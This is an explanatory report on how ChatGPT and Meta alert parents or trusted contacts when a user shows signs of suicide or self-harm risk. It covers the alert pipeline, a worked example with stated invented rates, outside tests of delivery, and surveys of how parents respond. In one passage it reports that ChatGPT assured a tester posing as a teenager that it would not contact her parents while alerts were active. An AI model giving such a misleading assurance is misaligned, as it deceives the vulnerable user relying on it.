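# When AI systems alert ordinary people to someone at risk: do they respond well, and what helps them?

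## How an AI alert to an ordinary person is meant to work

Companies that run AI chatbots have begun to scan conversations for signs that a user may be in danger, most often of suicide or self-harm, and to warn the user's family or friends. OpenAI started doing this for teenagers on ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. Suppose the teenager then tells ChatGPT that she no longer wants to be alive. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software flags the conversation and a small team of specially trained staff reviews it. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts her father by text message, email and phone notification. He cannot read what she wrote, and he probably has no training in what to do next.

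The father receives an *alert*, a message telling one person that another may be in danger. He is the *recipient*, and his daughter is the *person at risk*. A *handoff* occurs when an AI system passes a risk it has detected to a human who should act on it. A *lay responder* is a recipient whose job is not crisis care, such as a parent, a friend or a volunteer. The alert can help the daughter only if her father acts on it, so it matters whether lay responders act well and what preparation or wording helps them.

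### The steps of the handoff

Someone has to set the system up beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, added in May 2026, that lets an adult user nominate one other adult. That person can be alerted only if they accept the role within a week. A company spokesperson spoke of "good adoption" in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) but gave no figure.

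Once the link exists, the software must first detect signs of risk. It works only from what a person types, so it picks up talk of self-harm rather than danger itself. It may flag a novelist writing about self-harm and will miss a teenager who has decided to tell no one. Some signs also build up slowly, so a single message can look harmless when the longer conversation does not. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) raises this difficulty mainly in connection with violence, but it applies equally to despair.

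The next step is *human review*, in which company staff check what the software flagged before any alert goes out. Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and judge intent, which automated systems often miss. Meta runs a similar scheme for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), staff review every chat the software flags and alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta says it will do this while it improves its detection, so it is unclear how long the check will last.

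OpenAI aims to complete human review of trusted-contact alerts in under an hour, which is quick for human reviewers but still a long time for someone in immediate danger. Meanwhile, ChatGPT tells the adult user that their contact may hear from the company and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves, so some users may reach out before any alert is sent.

The company then sends the message, but it may not arrive, because phones run flat, numbers change and email goes to spam. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, listed gaps in public knowledge in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They include how long notifications take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one that it should have sent. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, its testers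 later got no alerts at all on new linked accounts.

The recipient of an alert has to notice it and understand it. A father who is asleep, driving, or used to swiping notifications away may not see it for hours. The companies' message to a trusted contact states that self-harm came up in a way that may be concerning, encourages the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It leaves out the conversation to protect the user's privacy. The recipient therefore can't tell from the alert whether the person at risk mentioned a passing thought or a plan for that night, which call for different responses.

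Acting might mean knocking on a bedroom door, asking a direct question, staying close, or phoning a crisis line for advice. The last step is to connect the person at risk to care, such as a doctor, a therapist or an emergency department. No company does this for the family. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the notifications are no substitute for professional care or emergency services. The parent's role is therefore to connect the child to care more than to provide it, although a calm conversation at the right moment may help a lot by itself.

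In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), promised that for users under 18 the company would try to reach the parents first, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. When OpenAI released its parental controls two weeks later, it was still working out the process for contacting the authorities.

### Why a parent or friend, and not a crisis line or the police

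Unlike most parents, crisis line counsellors have practised the kind of conversation that the father is about to improvise, though how much they have practised varies. In 2023, CrisisCrowd surveyed counsellors at the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the American national service for phone, text and chat. Some centres had trainees listen in on dozens of real calls and do extensive role-play, while others trained people in two weeks or less without letting them hear a real call.

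The 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) also requires counsellors to request emergency services, with or without the person's consent, if someone at imminent risk cannot or will not take steps to stay safe and gentler options have run out. Fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, according to 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*. Police officers have more authority than counsellors, since in many places they can enter a home or take someone to hospital against their will. A parent has some authority over a fifteen-year-old and can drive her to a doctor. A friend who has agreed to be an adult's trusted contact can only try to persuade them or call emergency services, as anyone could.

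Duties also differ. The 988 policy sets out what counsellors must do, and therapists have professional and legal obligations that vary from place to place. A speaker on a Crisis Now podcast argued that a therapist who hears a specific suicide plan must alert civil authorities, while an AI system has no such obligation. Parents have a general legal duty to look after a minor child. A friend usually has no such duty, and accepting an invitation from ChatGPT probably doesn't create one.

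The crisis line and the father each have advantages in availability. A crisis line is staffed day and night, and if the local centre doesn't pick up, a national backup centre takes the call. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* found that in May 2026 the share of calls answered within the caller's state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. But 988 counsellors cannot see a caller's exact location. In rare situations they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the call, CBS News reported. The father may already be in the next room, though he may also be unreachable for hours.

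He also knows her, which a professional on the phone does not, and this is the reason designers give most often. OpenAI justifies the trusted contact by saying that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs the violence-prevention company Moonshot, makes the more practical argument that telling a parent gives the family a chance to step in early and seek help.

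That argument assumes that parents don't already know, and there is evidence that many don't. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* compared reports from young people in the United States with their caregivers' reports about them. In 5.0% of pairs, both reported that the young person had thoughts of suicide, and in another 8.3% the young person reported such thoughts but the caregiver denied them. So about six in ten of the young people who reported suicidal thoughts had a caregiver who was apparently unaware. An older and much smaller clinical study, *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, found that parents' answers identified 57% of the 23 adolescents who described themselves as suicidal. Both studies suggest that an alert would often tell parents something they didn't know, though neither shows that parents who find out will handle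 it well.

Privacy and public unease are both reasons not to alert the police in particular. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company might refer imminent threats to other people to law enforcement but was not referring cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024), from the nonprofit that administers 988, notes that American adults still worry about police involvement even though emergency interventions are rare.

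Companies differ on whom to alert. Meta already alerts emergency services to credible suicide risks in Facebook and Instagram posts, and made over 19,000 such referrals in the year before its 2026 announcement. It is building the same ability for conversations with its chatbot. The case for social connection also has a weakness. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and one would expect such people to be the least likely to nominate a friend.

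A parent who gets an alert can also call 988 about the child. The 988 Lifeline policy requires counsellors to work with such third parties in the least invasive and most collaborative way they can.

### A worked example

Companies have not published the error rates needed to work out how many people such a system might help, so every rate below is invented to show how the steps combine.

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 users in one week, all of whom have a parent or friend linked to their account. If the *base rate*, the share of all users who are in danger at a given time, is 0.15%, then 1,500 of them are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around the same share of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are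 hard to detect and that its estimate may change significantly. The estimate is also based on what people type, so it leaves out people who are in danger but never mention it and includes some who mention it but are not in danger.

Now suppose the software catches 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,200 of the 1,500 people at risk, and 9,985 of the other 998,500. Only about 11% of the flags are correct, because so few people are at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

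Reviewers greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. If they pass 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 1,080 true alerts go out along with about 499 *false alarms*, meaning alerts about people who were not in danger. Roughly 68% of alerts are then correct. Working in odds gives the same result. The starting odds are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 0.0015. The software multiplies them by 80 (0.80 divided by 0.01) and the reviewers by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), which gives about 2.16 to 1. But there are also 420 *missed cases*, meaning people in danger who were never the subject of an alert. The software overlooked 300 of them and the reviewers dismissed 120.

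These rates may be generous. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, pooled studies of software that predicts suicidal behaviour and found a multiplier of just under 10, not 80. In those studies, only 6% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The comparison is rough, because predicting what someone will do is harder than noticing what they have just written. Workload is a more immediate worry. In the example, a million users produce 11,185 flags a week, or 67 an hour around the clock, and ChatGPT has more than a billion users. A small team could not keep up with that rate across many linked accounts. Real software presumably flags far fewer than 1% of ordinary users, and probably misses more people at risk as a result.

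The remaining steps depend on people. Suppose 90% of true alerts arrive in time, recipients read 80% of those and act on 70% of the ones they read, and the action helps in 60% of cases. Acting here means understanding the message and doing something about it. Helping includes connecting the person at risk to care and any good the recipient does directly.

| Step | Assumed success rate | People at risk still in the chain |
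|---|---|---|
| In danger | | 1,500 |
| Software flags the conversation | 80% | 1,200 |
| Reviewers pass it on | 90% | 1,080 |
| Alert arrives in time | 90% | 972 |
| Recipient reads it | 80% | 778 |
| Recipient acts | 70% | 544 |
| The action helps | 60% | 327 |

About 327 of the 1,500 people (22%) get help, even though every step succeeds at least 60% of the time. Of the 1,173 who don't get help, 753 had an alert sent about them and 420 did not.

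Getting more readers to act could help more people than perfecting the software. If the software caught all 1,500 people and nothing else changed, the number helped would rise from 327 to 408. If the software stayed the same but 90% of readers acted instead of 70%, the number would rise to 420. Because the rates multiply, a 10% relative improvement at any step raises the final number by 10%, and the weakest steps have the most room to improve.

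Detecting more of the people at risk can also make recipients less likely to act. Suppose the company makes the software more sensitive, so that it catches 90% of people at risk but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. True alerts rise to 1,215, but false alarms triple to about 1,498, so most alerts are now wrong. If recipients learned to discount alerts, and the share who act fell from 70% to 60%, the system would help about 315 people, fewer than before. Finding out how recipients actually respond to false alarms requires experiments.

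This calculation overstates the system's benefit in at least three ways. It assumes that everyone has a linked contact; if only a fifth of users did, and they were typical of the rest, the 327 would fall to about 65. It also counts people as helped even if they would have found help without an alert, and it leaves out any harm an alert does to the person it concerns or their family. In addition, each rate applies only to cases that got through the step before, so multiplying rates from different studies is unreliable if the studies covered different people.

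### Which research bears on which step

Research on most of these steps predates the chatbots. Accuracy studies and outside tests of products provide evidence on detection, review and sending. The closest thing to a direct measurement of arrival and reading comes from services that alert volunteers by phone to a nearby cardiac arrest or overdose, because these services can record who responded and how fast. But their volunteers signed up for a physical emergency with a clear task, unlike a parent reading a vague message about a daughter. Experiments that vary the wording, timing or number of warning messages provide evidence on reading and understanding.

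Research on bystanders examines whether people then act. The *bystander effect* is the finding that a person is often less likely to help when others are present. One explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. An alert to one named parent ought to avoid much of this, but an alert to several friends at once might not.

Suicide prevention research also covers this step. A *gatekeeper* is someone in a position to notice a person at risk and guide them to help, such as a teacher or a flatmate. *Gatekeeper training* is a course, often of one to a few hours, in spotting warning signs, asking about suicide and referring to care. Trials of it commonly measure knowledge and *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence that they could carry out a task, in this case helping someone at risk. *Helping behaviour*, what a person actually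 did for someone at risk, is harder to measure but more relevant to the 70% in the example. Evidence for the 60% has to come from studies that follow the people at risk and measure whether having a trained or nominated helper made them safer.

Few studies test the whole chain. Doing so would require following everyone in danger, including the 420 people for whom no alert went out, to see whether they reached care.

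## What companies send to parents and trusted contacts, and what outside tests found

OpenAI has announced four kinds of alert about people who use ChatGPT, and Meta has announced two about teenagers who use its services. A parent or friend can receive one only after linking accounts, turning on supervision or accepting an invitation.

| Alert | Announced | Recipient | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
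| ChatGPT, self-harm (teenagers) | September 2025 | The linked parent | Signs of acute distress, after human review |
| Instagram searches | February 2026 | A parent using Instagram supervision | Repeated searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact (adults) | May 2026 | One adult whom the user chose | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, after human review |
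| ChatGPT, violence (teenagers) | July 2026 | The linked parent | A ban for conversations about violence |
| Meta AI conversations | July 2026 | A parent using Instagram supervision | Talk of suicide or self-harm, after human review |
| ChatGPT, eating disorders (teenagers) | August 2026 | The linked parent | Talk of behaviour that may point to disordered eating |

### What ChatGPT's alerts tell a parent

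Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, but both have to opt in (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page, a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If that parent is a father working a night shift, OpenAI does not alert the mother who is at home with their daughter.

Linking accounts turns the alerts on by default. The teenager can unlink at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. A parent might take that notice as a reason to check in, since a teenager who has begun to think about suicide has a motive to unlink. The alerts also stop once OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older.

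According to the help page, the parent gets a notice of what OpenAI detected, links to crisis helplines and other support, and a way to contact the company. The messages are short. Testers received two by email in August and September 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, quotes both. One named the child and said OpenAI had "recently detected a prompt" from them that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The other said the child had discussed behaviours "that may be associated with disordered eating".

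Neither email gave the time of the conversation. Including it would help the parent a good deal and reveal almost nothing about the teenager. A father who opens the email at breakfast can't tell whether his daughter wrote the message at three that morning or before school the previous day. The Institute recommends that OpenAI add the time and some more detail about the conversation.

OpenAI's descriptions of the parental alerts don't mention ChatGPT warning the teenager that a parent may hear about the conversation. When the Institute's testers used a 16-year-old's account with a linked parent and notifications turned on, ChatGPT said it would not contact her parents. This may be literally true, because the company sends the alert rather than the chatbot, but a teenager would be unlikely to read it that way. If she relied on that assurance and a parent then came to her about the alert, she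 would have good reason to feel deceived.

In July 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts to violence. These alerts go out after OpenAI bans a teenager's account for conversations about violent acts, and the person in danger may be someone other than the teenager. Vidhya Ramalingam of Moonshot, whom OpenAI consulted, described the notice as coming "with a route to more context". OpenAI's help page says self-harm alerts will include helplines but is vaguer about what accompanies a ban. Parents may need more guidance here, since the advice they know about helping a depressed child won't tell them what to do about one who has been writing threats. OpenAI also can't detect anything further from a banned account, so a lack of later alerts doesn't mean the danger has passed.

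OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on August 18 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), along with study tools and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The company said it would limit what it shared and focus on moments when offline support may matter most. According to the Institute, the alerts did not start working until September 10, and OpenAI did not tell parents when they went live. For about three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could reasonably have taken the lack of an alert as good news when OpenAI was not yet sending any.

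### Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI requires both people in a Trusted Contact arrangement to be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The invitation explains the role, so the contact has thought about it at least once before any alert arrives. Either person can end the arrangement.

The alert reaches the contact by email or text message, or inside ChatGPT if they have an account. OpenAI acknowledges that the alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". When it announced the parental alerts, the company similarly acknowledged that it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent.

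Warning adult ChatGPT users before alerting their trusted contact is more respectful than contacting a friend behind their backs. But it also gives a reluctant user time to remove the contact, which users can do in the settings at any moment. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact while reviewers are still reading would cancel the alert.

OpenAI designed the feature with advice from the American Psychological Association and from its own network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries. Their advice probably improves the message, but it can't replace testing it with the people who will receive it. The announcement reports no test of whether contacts understood the alert or knew what to do next.

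### Meta's lower threshold

Meta's first alerts to parents concerned teenagers' searches on Instagram. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that Instagram already blocks teenagers' searches for suicide and self-harm content and directs them to helplines. Since early 2026 it has also notified a supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly tries such searches within a short period. Meta told parents and teenagers about the alerts before sending any, and later extended them to the European Union, Brazil and India. PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* (2026) pointed out that only parents enrolled in Instagram's supervision programme receive them.

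A search is a weaker signal than a conversation because it is only a few words without context. A teenager might search because she is worried about a friend or has an essay to write. Requiring several attempts in a short time should filter out some of these cases, though a worried friend may also search more than once.

In July, Meta added alerts about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and promised them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026. By late October, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the alerts as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, and asked its readers how prepared they were for the conversation that follows an alert.

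Meta's reviewers alert the parent even when they can't tell what the teenager meant, whereas OpenAI's look for signs of acute distress. In theory, Meta's policy produces more false alarms but misses fewer teenagers in danger. Which policy is better depends largely on how parents react to a false alarm, and neither company has shown that it knows. Meta gives parents expert resources for talking with their teenager. It also got feedback from more than 75 clinicians, but its press release describes that feedback as a way to improve the chatbot's answers to teenagers.

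### Testing whether the alerts arrive

Outsiders can test part of this by posing as teenagers in distress and checking whether the linked parent account receives anything. Common Sense Media assessed ChatGPT in October 2025, soon after the parental controls appeared. It found that OpenAI had improved its safety features for teenagers but that critical gaps remained, and it rated the product "High Risk". Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a much larger test in 2026, with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after.

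The Institute tested the alerts in two ways. For the first, testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, each linked to a parent account before the conversation began. In each conversation, they played one of four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old who was suicidal, a 13-year-old who was harming herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, and the suicidal character asked outright for help with a plan.

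The second way was a by-product of the Institute's wider mental health testing. Testers sent hundreds of prompts on many conditions from an account registered to a 13-year-old before the launch, and from another such account after it. Psychiatrists judged in advance which prompts warranted a *crisis resource*, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| Test | Prompts | Prompts warranting a crisis resource | Alerts received | Delay |
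|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linked account, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| One linked account, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Both within an hour |
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | |

Press coverage concentrated on the middle row, as in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). All 450 prompts came from a single account, so the two alerts don't imply a detection rate of less than 1%. A parent who has learned that a child is talking about suicide doesn't need 250 more messages saying so. One alert about self-harm and one about eating, both within the hour, is arguably close to what a sensible system would send.

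Still, a fair complaint is that OpenAI sent no second alert on either subject, even though the testers kept returning to both. A father who had a reassuring talk with his daughter after the first alert might take the lack of further alerts as a sign that she had improved.

The result from the new accounts is more worrying, because each account represents a separate teenager whose parent heard nothing. Although the sample is small, the true alert rate for such conversations is unlikely to be much above 20%. At that rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of no alerts in thirteen conversations (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). This estimate assumes that the accounts were ready to receive alerts and that the conversations were roughly independent.

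The worked example in the previous section assumed that an alert would arrive in time for about 65% of people at risk. If that share were 20% and everything else stayed the same, the number of people helped would fall from 327 to about 101.

The Institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure for all four invented teenagers, which is doubtful only for the suicidal 14-year-old. She lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A careful reviewer might well have decided, perhaps rightly, not to alert the parent on file. It might have been better to contact someone else, but apart from parents, the parental alert system can contact only the emergency services.

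### Why the new accounts produced nothing

The Institute's explanation is that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would be poorly protected. That would be a bad flaw, since parents are least likely to already know about a teenager's suicidal thoughts when the teenager first mentions them.

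The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they were also older and on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. The Institute dates the self-harm email to August 28, three days after its post-launch testing began. Unless the testers had already been using that account, its history of sensitive conversations covered days, not the weeks the Institute describes. A better experiment would take several accounts on the same plan, linked for the same length of time, give them different histories, and then make the same disclosure on each.

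OpenAI offered a different explanation. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, it told the Institute that parent and teenage accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, then updated a help page to say so. A spokesperson told Reuters that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The company told Tech Times UK that it uses the time to check identities, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. The delay applies once, when the accounts are first linked, and OpenAI said it has committed to alerting parents in less than an hour from then on.

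The testers replied that none of their accounts produced an alert, though some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, said the failures extended "well beyond that window".

OpenAI's point weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. If only six of the accounts had been active, for instance, the same calculation would be compatible with a success rate of around 40%, still well below what most parents would expect from a feature described as a safety notification. The delay is also a problem. A mother who becomes frightened for her son one evening and links their accounts may not be alerted if he is at risk in the first few hours, and OpenAI's help page did not warn of this until the Institute's review.

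Testers could settle much of the dispute by waiting a full day after linking accounts, recording when each account became active, and running the same conversations again. OpenAI could settle more of it by reporting, for each test account, whether its software flagged the conversation and what the reviewers decided. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the software missed the disclosures, the reviewers dismissed them, or the alerts were sent but never arrived.

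The Institute has interests that could bias it for or against OpenAI. It belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's own statement, its funding comes from philanthropy and from industry, including the makers of some of the products it evaluates, and it keeps full editorial control. OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media when it designed the parental controls, and Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's 2025 announcement.

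### Other routes to a parent

Besides alerting a parent, ChatGPT can urge the teenager to tell someone, and the Institute's results were better on this measure. Among 201 distinct prompts that its psychiatrists had marked as warranting a crisis resource, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it. A teenager who takes that advice can choose how much to tell a parent, and the parent doesn't have to explain how they found out.

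Other parts of the replies got worse. The share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. Replies also used urgent language such as "right now" or "call 911" less often. The Institute cautions that it ran the two rounds of testing one after the other, so changes to the underlying model could account for some of the difference. These figures matter because when a parent gets no alert, the teenager has only the chatbot's reply to go on.

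Parental alerts don't work for teenagers who have no linked parent. The Institute suggests that OpenAI either create an alternative for them or make linking compulsory. The alerts can also miss teenagers who register as adults. OpenAI tries to identify these teenagers from how they use ChatGPT, but it did not move the testers' accounts out of the adult version. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school and even giving their age as 13, which ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies.

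Faster alerts seem possible. When the Institute evaluated AI mental health apps built for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT could not simply copy those apps, because they serve far fewer people and the families who install them have presumably accepted closer monitoring. Still, a phone call from any service is much harder to overlook than an email.

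### What the tests leave out and the companies don't publish

Testers who pose as teenagers can find out whether an alert goes out, how long it takes and what it contains, but not how a parent would respond to it. In the Institute's tests, the "parent" who received the email was a colleague who knew that no child was in danger. A realistic test would mean frightening a real parent with a false alert about their child, which few ethics committees would approve. Researchers can show consenting parents a simulated alert and ask what they would do, but people don't always accurately predict how they would behave in a crisis.

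The tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. All the invented teenagers in the first test were in trouble, so every alert about them would have been justified. The second test included hundreds of prompts that did not warrant a crisis resource, but the testers sent them from the same accounts as the serious ones, so it is impossible to tell how the system would have treated them alone. Measuring false alarms would take separate linked accounts for, say, a teenager writing a sad short story or one researching suicide prevention for school.

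OpenAI has the data to answer many of these questions, but its announcements of the four alerts don't give the number of linked accounts, alerts sent, false alarms or recipients who acted in response. In October 2026 the Institute concluded that the company had published no feature-level safety data that parents or schools could use to check the claims it made at launch. Meta has published a count of referrals to emergency services, but this doesn't provide the missing data on alerts to parents.

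The same month, OpenAI released early findings on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The figures here come from Reuters' account of those findings, carried by Geo News. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

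That last figure describes what people did after receiving a message, which is the kind of evidence needed for the alerts. OpenAI can't see what parents do at home, but it could probably record whether they opened the alert and followed the link to a helpline. It could also ask them a week later whether the concern was real, whether they spoke to their child and whether the child saw anyone afterwards. Some parents wouldn't answer, and those who had handled it badly might be the least likely to. Even so, a few hundred replies would be much better than the invented rates in the worked example.

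### What the law requires

Two US state laws require companies to have their chatbots respond to suicidal users, but neither requires the companies to alert anyone else, such as a parent or friend. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. New York has imposed a similar duty on operators of AI companions since November 2025.

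The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health information, which probably includes a report of suicidal thoughts. To share it, a company needs explicit consent or one of a short list of other justifications. One is protecting someone's life, but only when the person is unable to consent. An adult who nominates a trusted contact has presumably agreed in advance, but a teenager who accepted a parent's invitation mainly to get access to ChatGPT may have thought less about what the company could share.

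From July 2027, the California law will also require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports don't have to include how many parents or friends the operators alerted, or what those people did.

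## How parents and friends react when they learn of a risk

The most direct evidence on what parents do after an alert comes from users of MMGuardian, a paid app that parents install on a child's phone. It scans the child's text messages, social media and web browsing, and alerts the parent to signs of suicide risk. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had received one of these alerts.

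Parents could take the survey only if they had received an alert in the previous 48 hours. Just over half began it on the day they saw the alert, and about three quarters within two days. Earlier studies of parents mostly relied on much older memories, or didn't record how old the memories were.

### Parents alerted by a monitoring app

These parents were unusual. Most were women (84%) and white (87%). More than half had thought about suicide themselves at some point, and 22% had attempted it. Their children were 14 on average. About three quarters of the children had received mental health treatment, and nearly two thirds were receiving it at the time. The parents had already received an average of about 15 of these alerts each, although a few who had received as many as 200 probably raise that average. A parent who has received many alerts about a child already in treatment is in a very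 different position from one who has never worried before and gets an email from OpenAI.

For 32% of the parents, the alert was the first they had heard of any risk. Ordinary parents would probably be surprised more often. In *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, caregivers were apparently unaware in about six in ten cases of suicidal thoughts and about seven in ten cases of vaguer thoughts of death. The two studies used different questions, but one likely reason for the gap is that some parents buy a monitoring app because they already know something is wrong.

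About 70% of the parents surveyed opened the alert within five minutes, and 88% within an hour. The second figure is higher than the 80% assumed in the worked example for recipients who would read an alert at all, but it is probably an overestimate, because parents who missed the alert had little chance of joining the survey.

Parents rated their feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Nervousness had the highest average rating (2.05), followed by sadness (1.69), feeling stupid (1.42), confusion (1.38) and guilt (1.31). Anger averaged only 0.56. Among the thoughts they rated, "We'll get through this" was highest (2.92) and "My child is manipulating" was lowest (0.52).

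Burke and colleagues seem to overstate how much the parents blamed themselves. They describe self-blame as the strongest of the parents' thoughts, based mainly on "I am responsible", which averaged 2.5. But a mother could agree with that and mean only that keeping her child safe is her job. "This is my fault" averaged 0.9, and milder regrets, such as wishing they had acted differently, averaged around 1.5. On these numbers, the typical parent was worried and somewhat regretful but expected the family to cope.

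The survey also asked what parents did next.

| What the parent did | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked the child directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Made the home safer, for example by locking up dangerous items | About a third |
| Limited the child's use of a phone or device | Nearly a third |
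| Limited the child's time with friends | Just under 10% |
| Reminded the child how good they have it, or how much the parents have done | 4% to 9% |

Parents most often told the child they loved them, talked to find out more, validated the child's feelings, helped with coping skills and discussed mental health. They least often punished the child, ignored the problem or sought emergency help. They weren't necessarily wrong to seek emergency help so rarely, because they rated the risk of a suicide attempt at only 0.77 out of 4, but nobody checked whether those ratings were right.

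However, a quarter of these parents were worried about their child and still did not ask about suicide, and a parent who doesn't ask can't easily tell a passing thought from a plan. Some may hold back because they fear that asking will plant the idea, which Burke calls a misconception in an interview with Varney (2025), *Research that is Changing How Parents Respond to Suicide Risk*. Parents restricted their child's phone about as often as they secured dangerous items, though the evidence for securing those items is much stronger. A teenager who loses her phone because of what she typed on it may decide to hide such things better.

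Burke and colleagues did not test whether guilty or frightened parents acted differently from calm ones. They recommend teaching parents to manage their emotions, and cite other research linking parents' emotional control to how well their children cope. That advice is reasonable, but nervousness could also prompt a parent to go and check on the child.

Most of the parents (186) shared care of their child with someone else. About 18% of these parents reported little or no agreement with the other carer about the risk and what to do, and about 25% reported poor communication about it. OpenAI alerts only one linked parent, so that parent often has to persuade another adult as well as talk to the child.

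About 72% of parents felt the alert had brought them closer to their child, and roughly a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Both figures are based on what parents reported, usually within days of the alert, and a teenager who feels spied on may not have told them yet.

A more basic limit is that the survey left out the parents least likely to act. Of the 1,463 who began the screening questions, 938 were eligible, 421 enrolled and 290 completed most of the survey. Burke and colleagues then removed the 73 who were not concerned about their child after reading the alert. This was reasonable, because MMGuardian deliberately sets its software to be sensitive, and it flags slang and messages about other people. But it partly explains why "ignored it" is rare in the results. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show what parents would have done without an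 alert. A mother whose son is already in treatment, for example, might have asked him about suicide that week anyway.

### What friends and partners do, and what the person at risk remembers

The parents in that survey described their own behaviour, and people tend to remember themselves as more helpful than they were. Researchers can check this by also asking people who received support, as Jorm, Reavley and colleagues (2026) did in *Supportive actions towards people with mental health problems in the community*, for which they surveyed 6,045 adults across Australia. The survey asked all respondents what they would do for someone close to them who might be suicidal. It also asked those who had recently supported such a person what they did, and those who had recently been suicidal what their supporter did.

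| Action | Would do it | Supporters who say they did it | People at risk who say their supporter did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about thoughts of suicide | 64% | 73% | 42% |
| Asked about a plan | 36% | 44% | 24% |
| Said how much suicide would hurt family and friends (discouraged) | 60% | 61% | 50% |
| Tried to make them understand that suicide is wrong (discouraged) | 45% | 41% | 35% |
| At immediate risk: encouraged professional help | 95% | 93% | 84% |
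| At immediate risk: made sure they were not alone | 92% | 91% | 65% |

The labels follow guidelines written by panels of professionals and people with experience of mental illness. The last column is based on fewer than 100 people, so its figures for people at immediate risk are uncertain.

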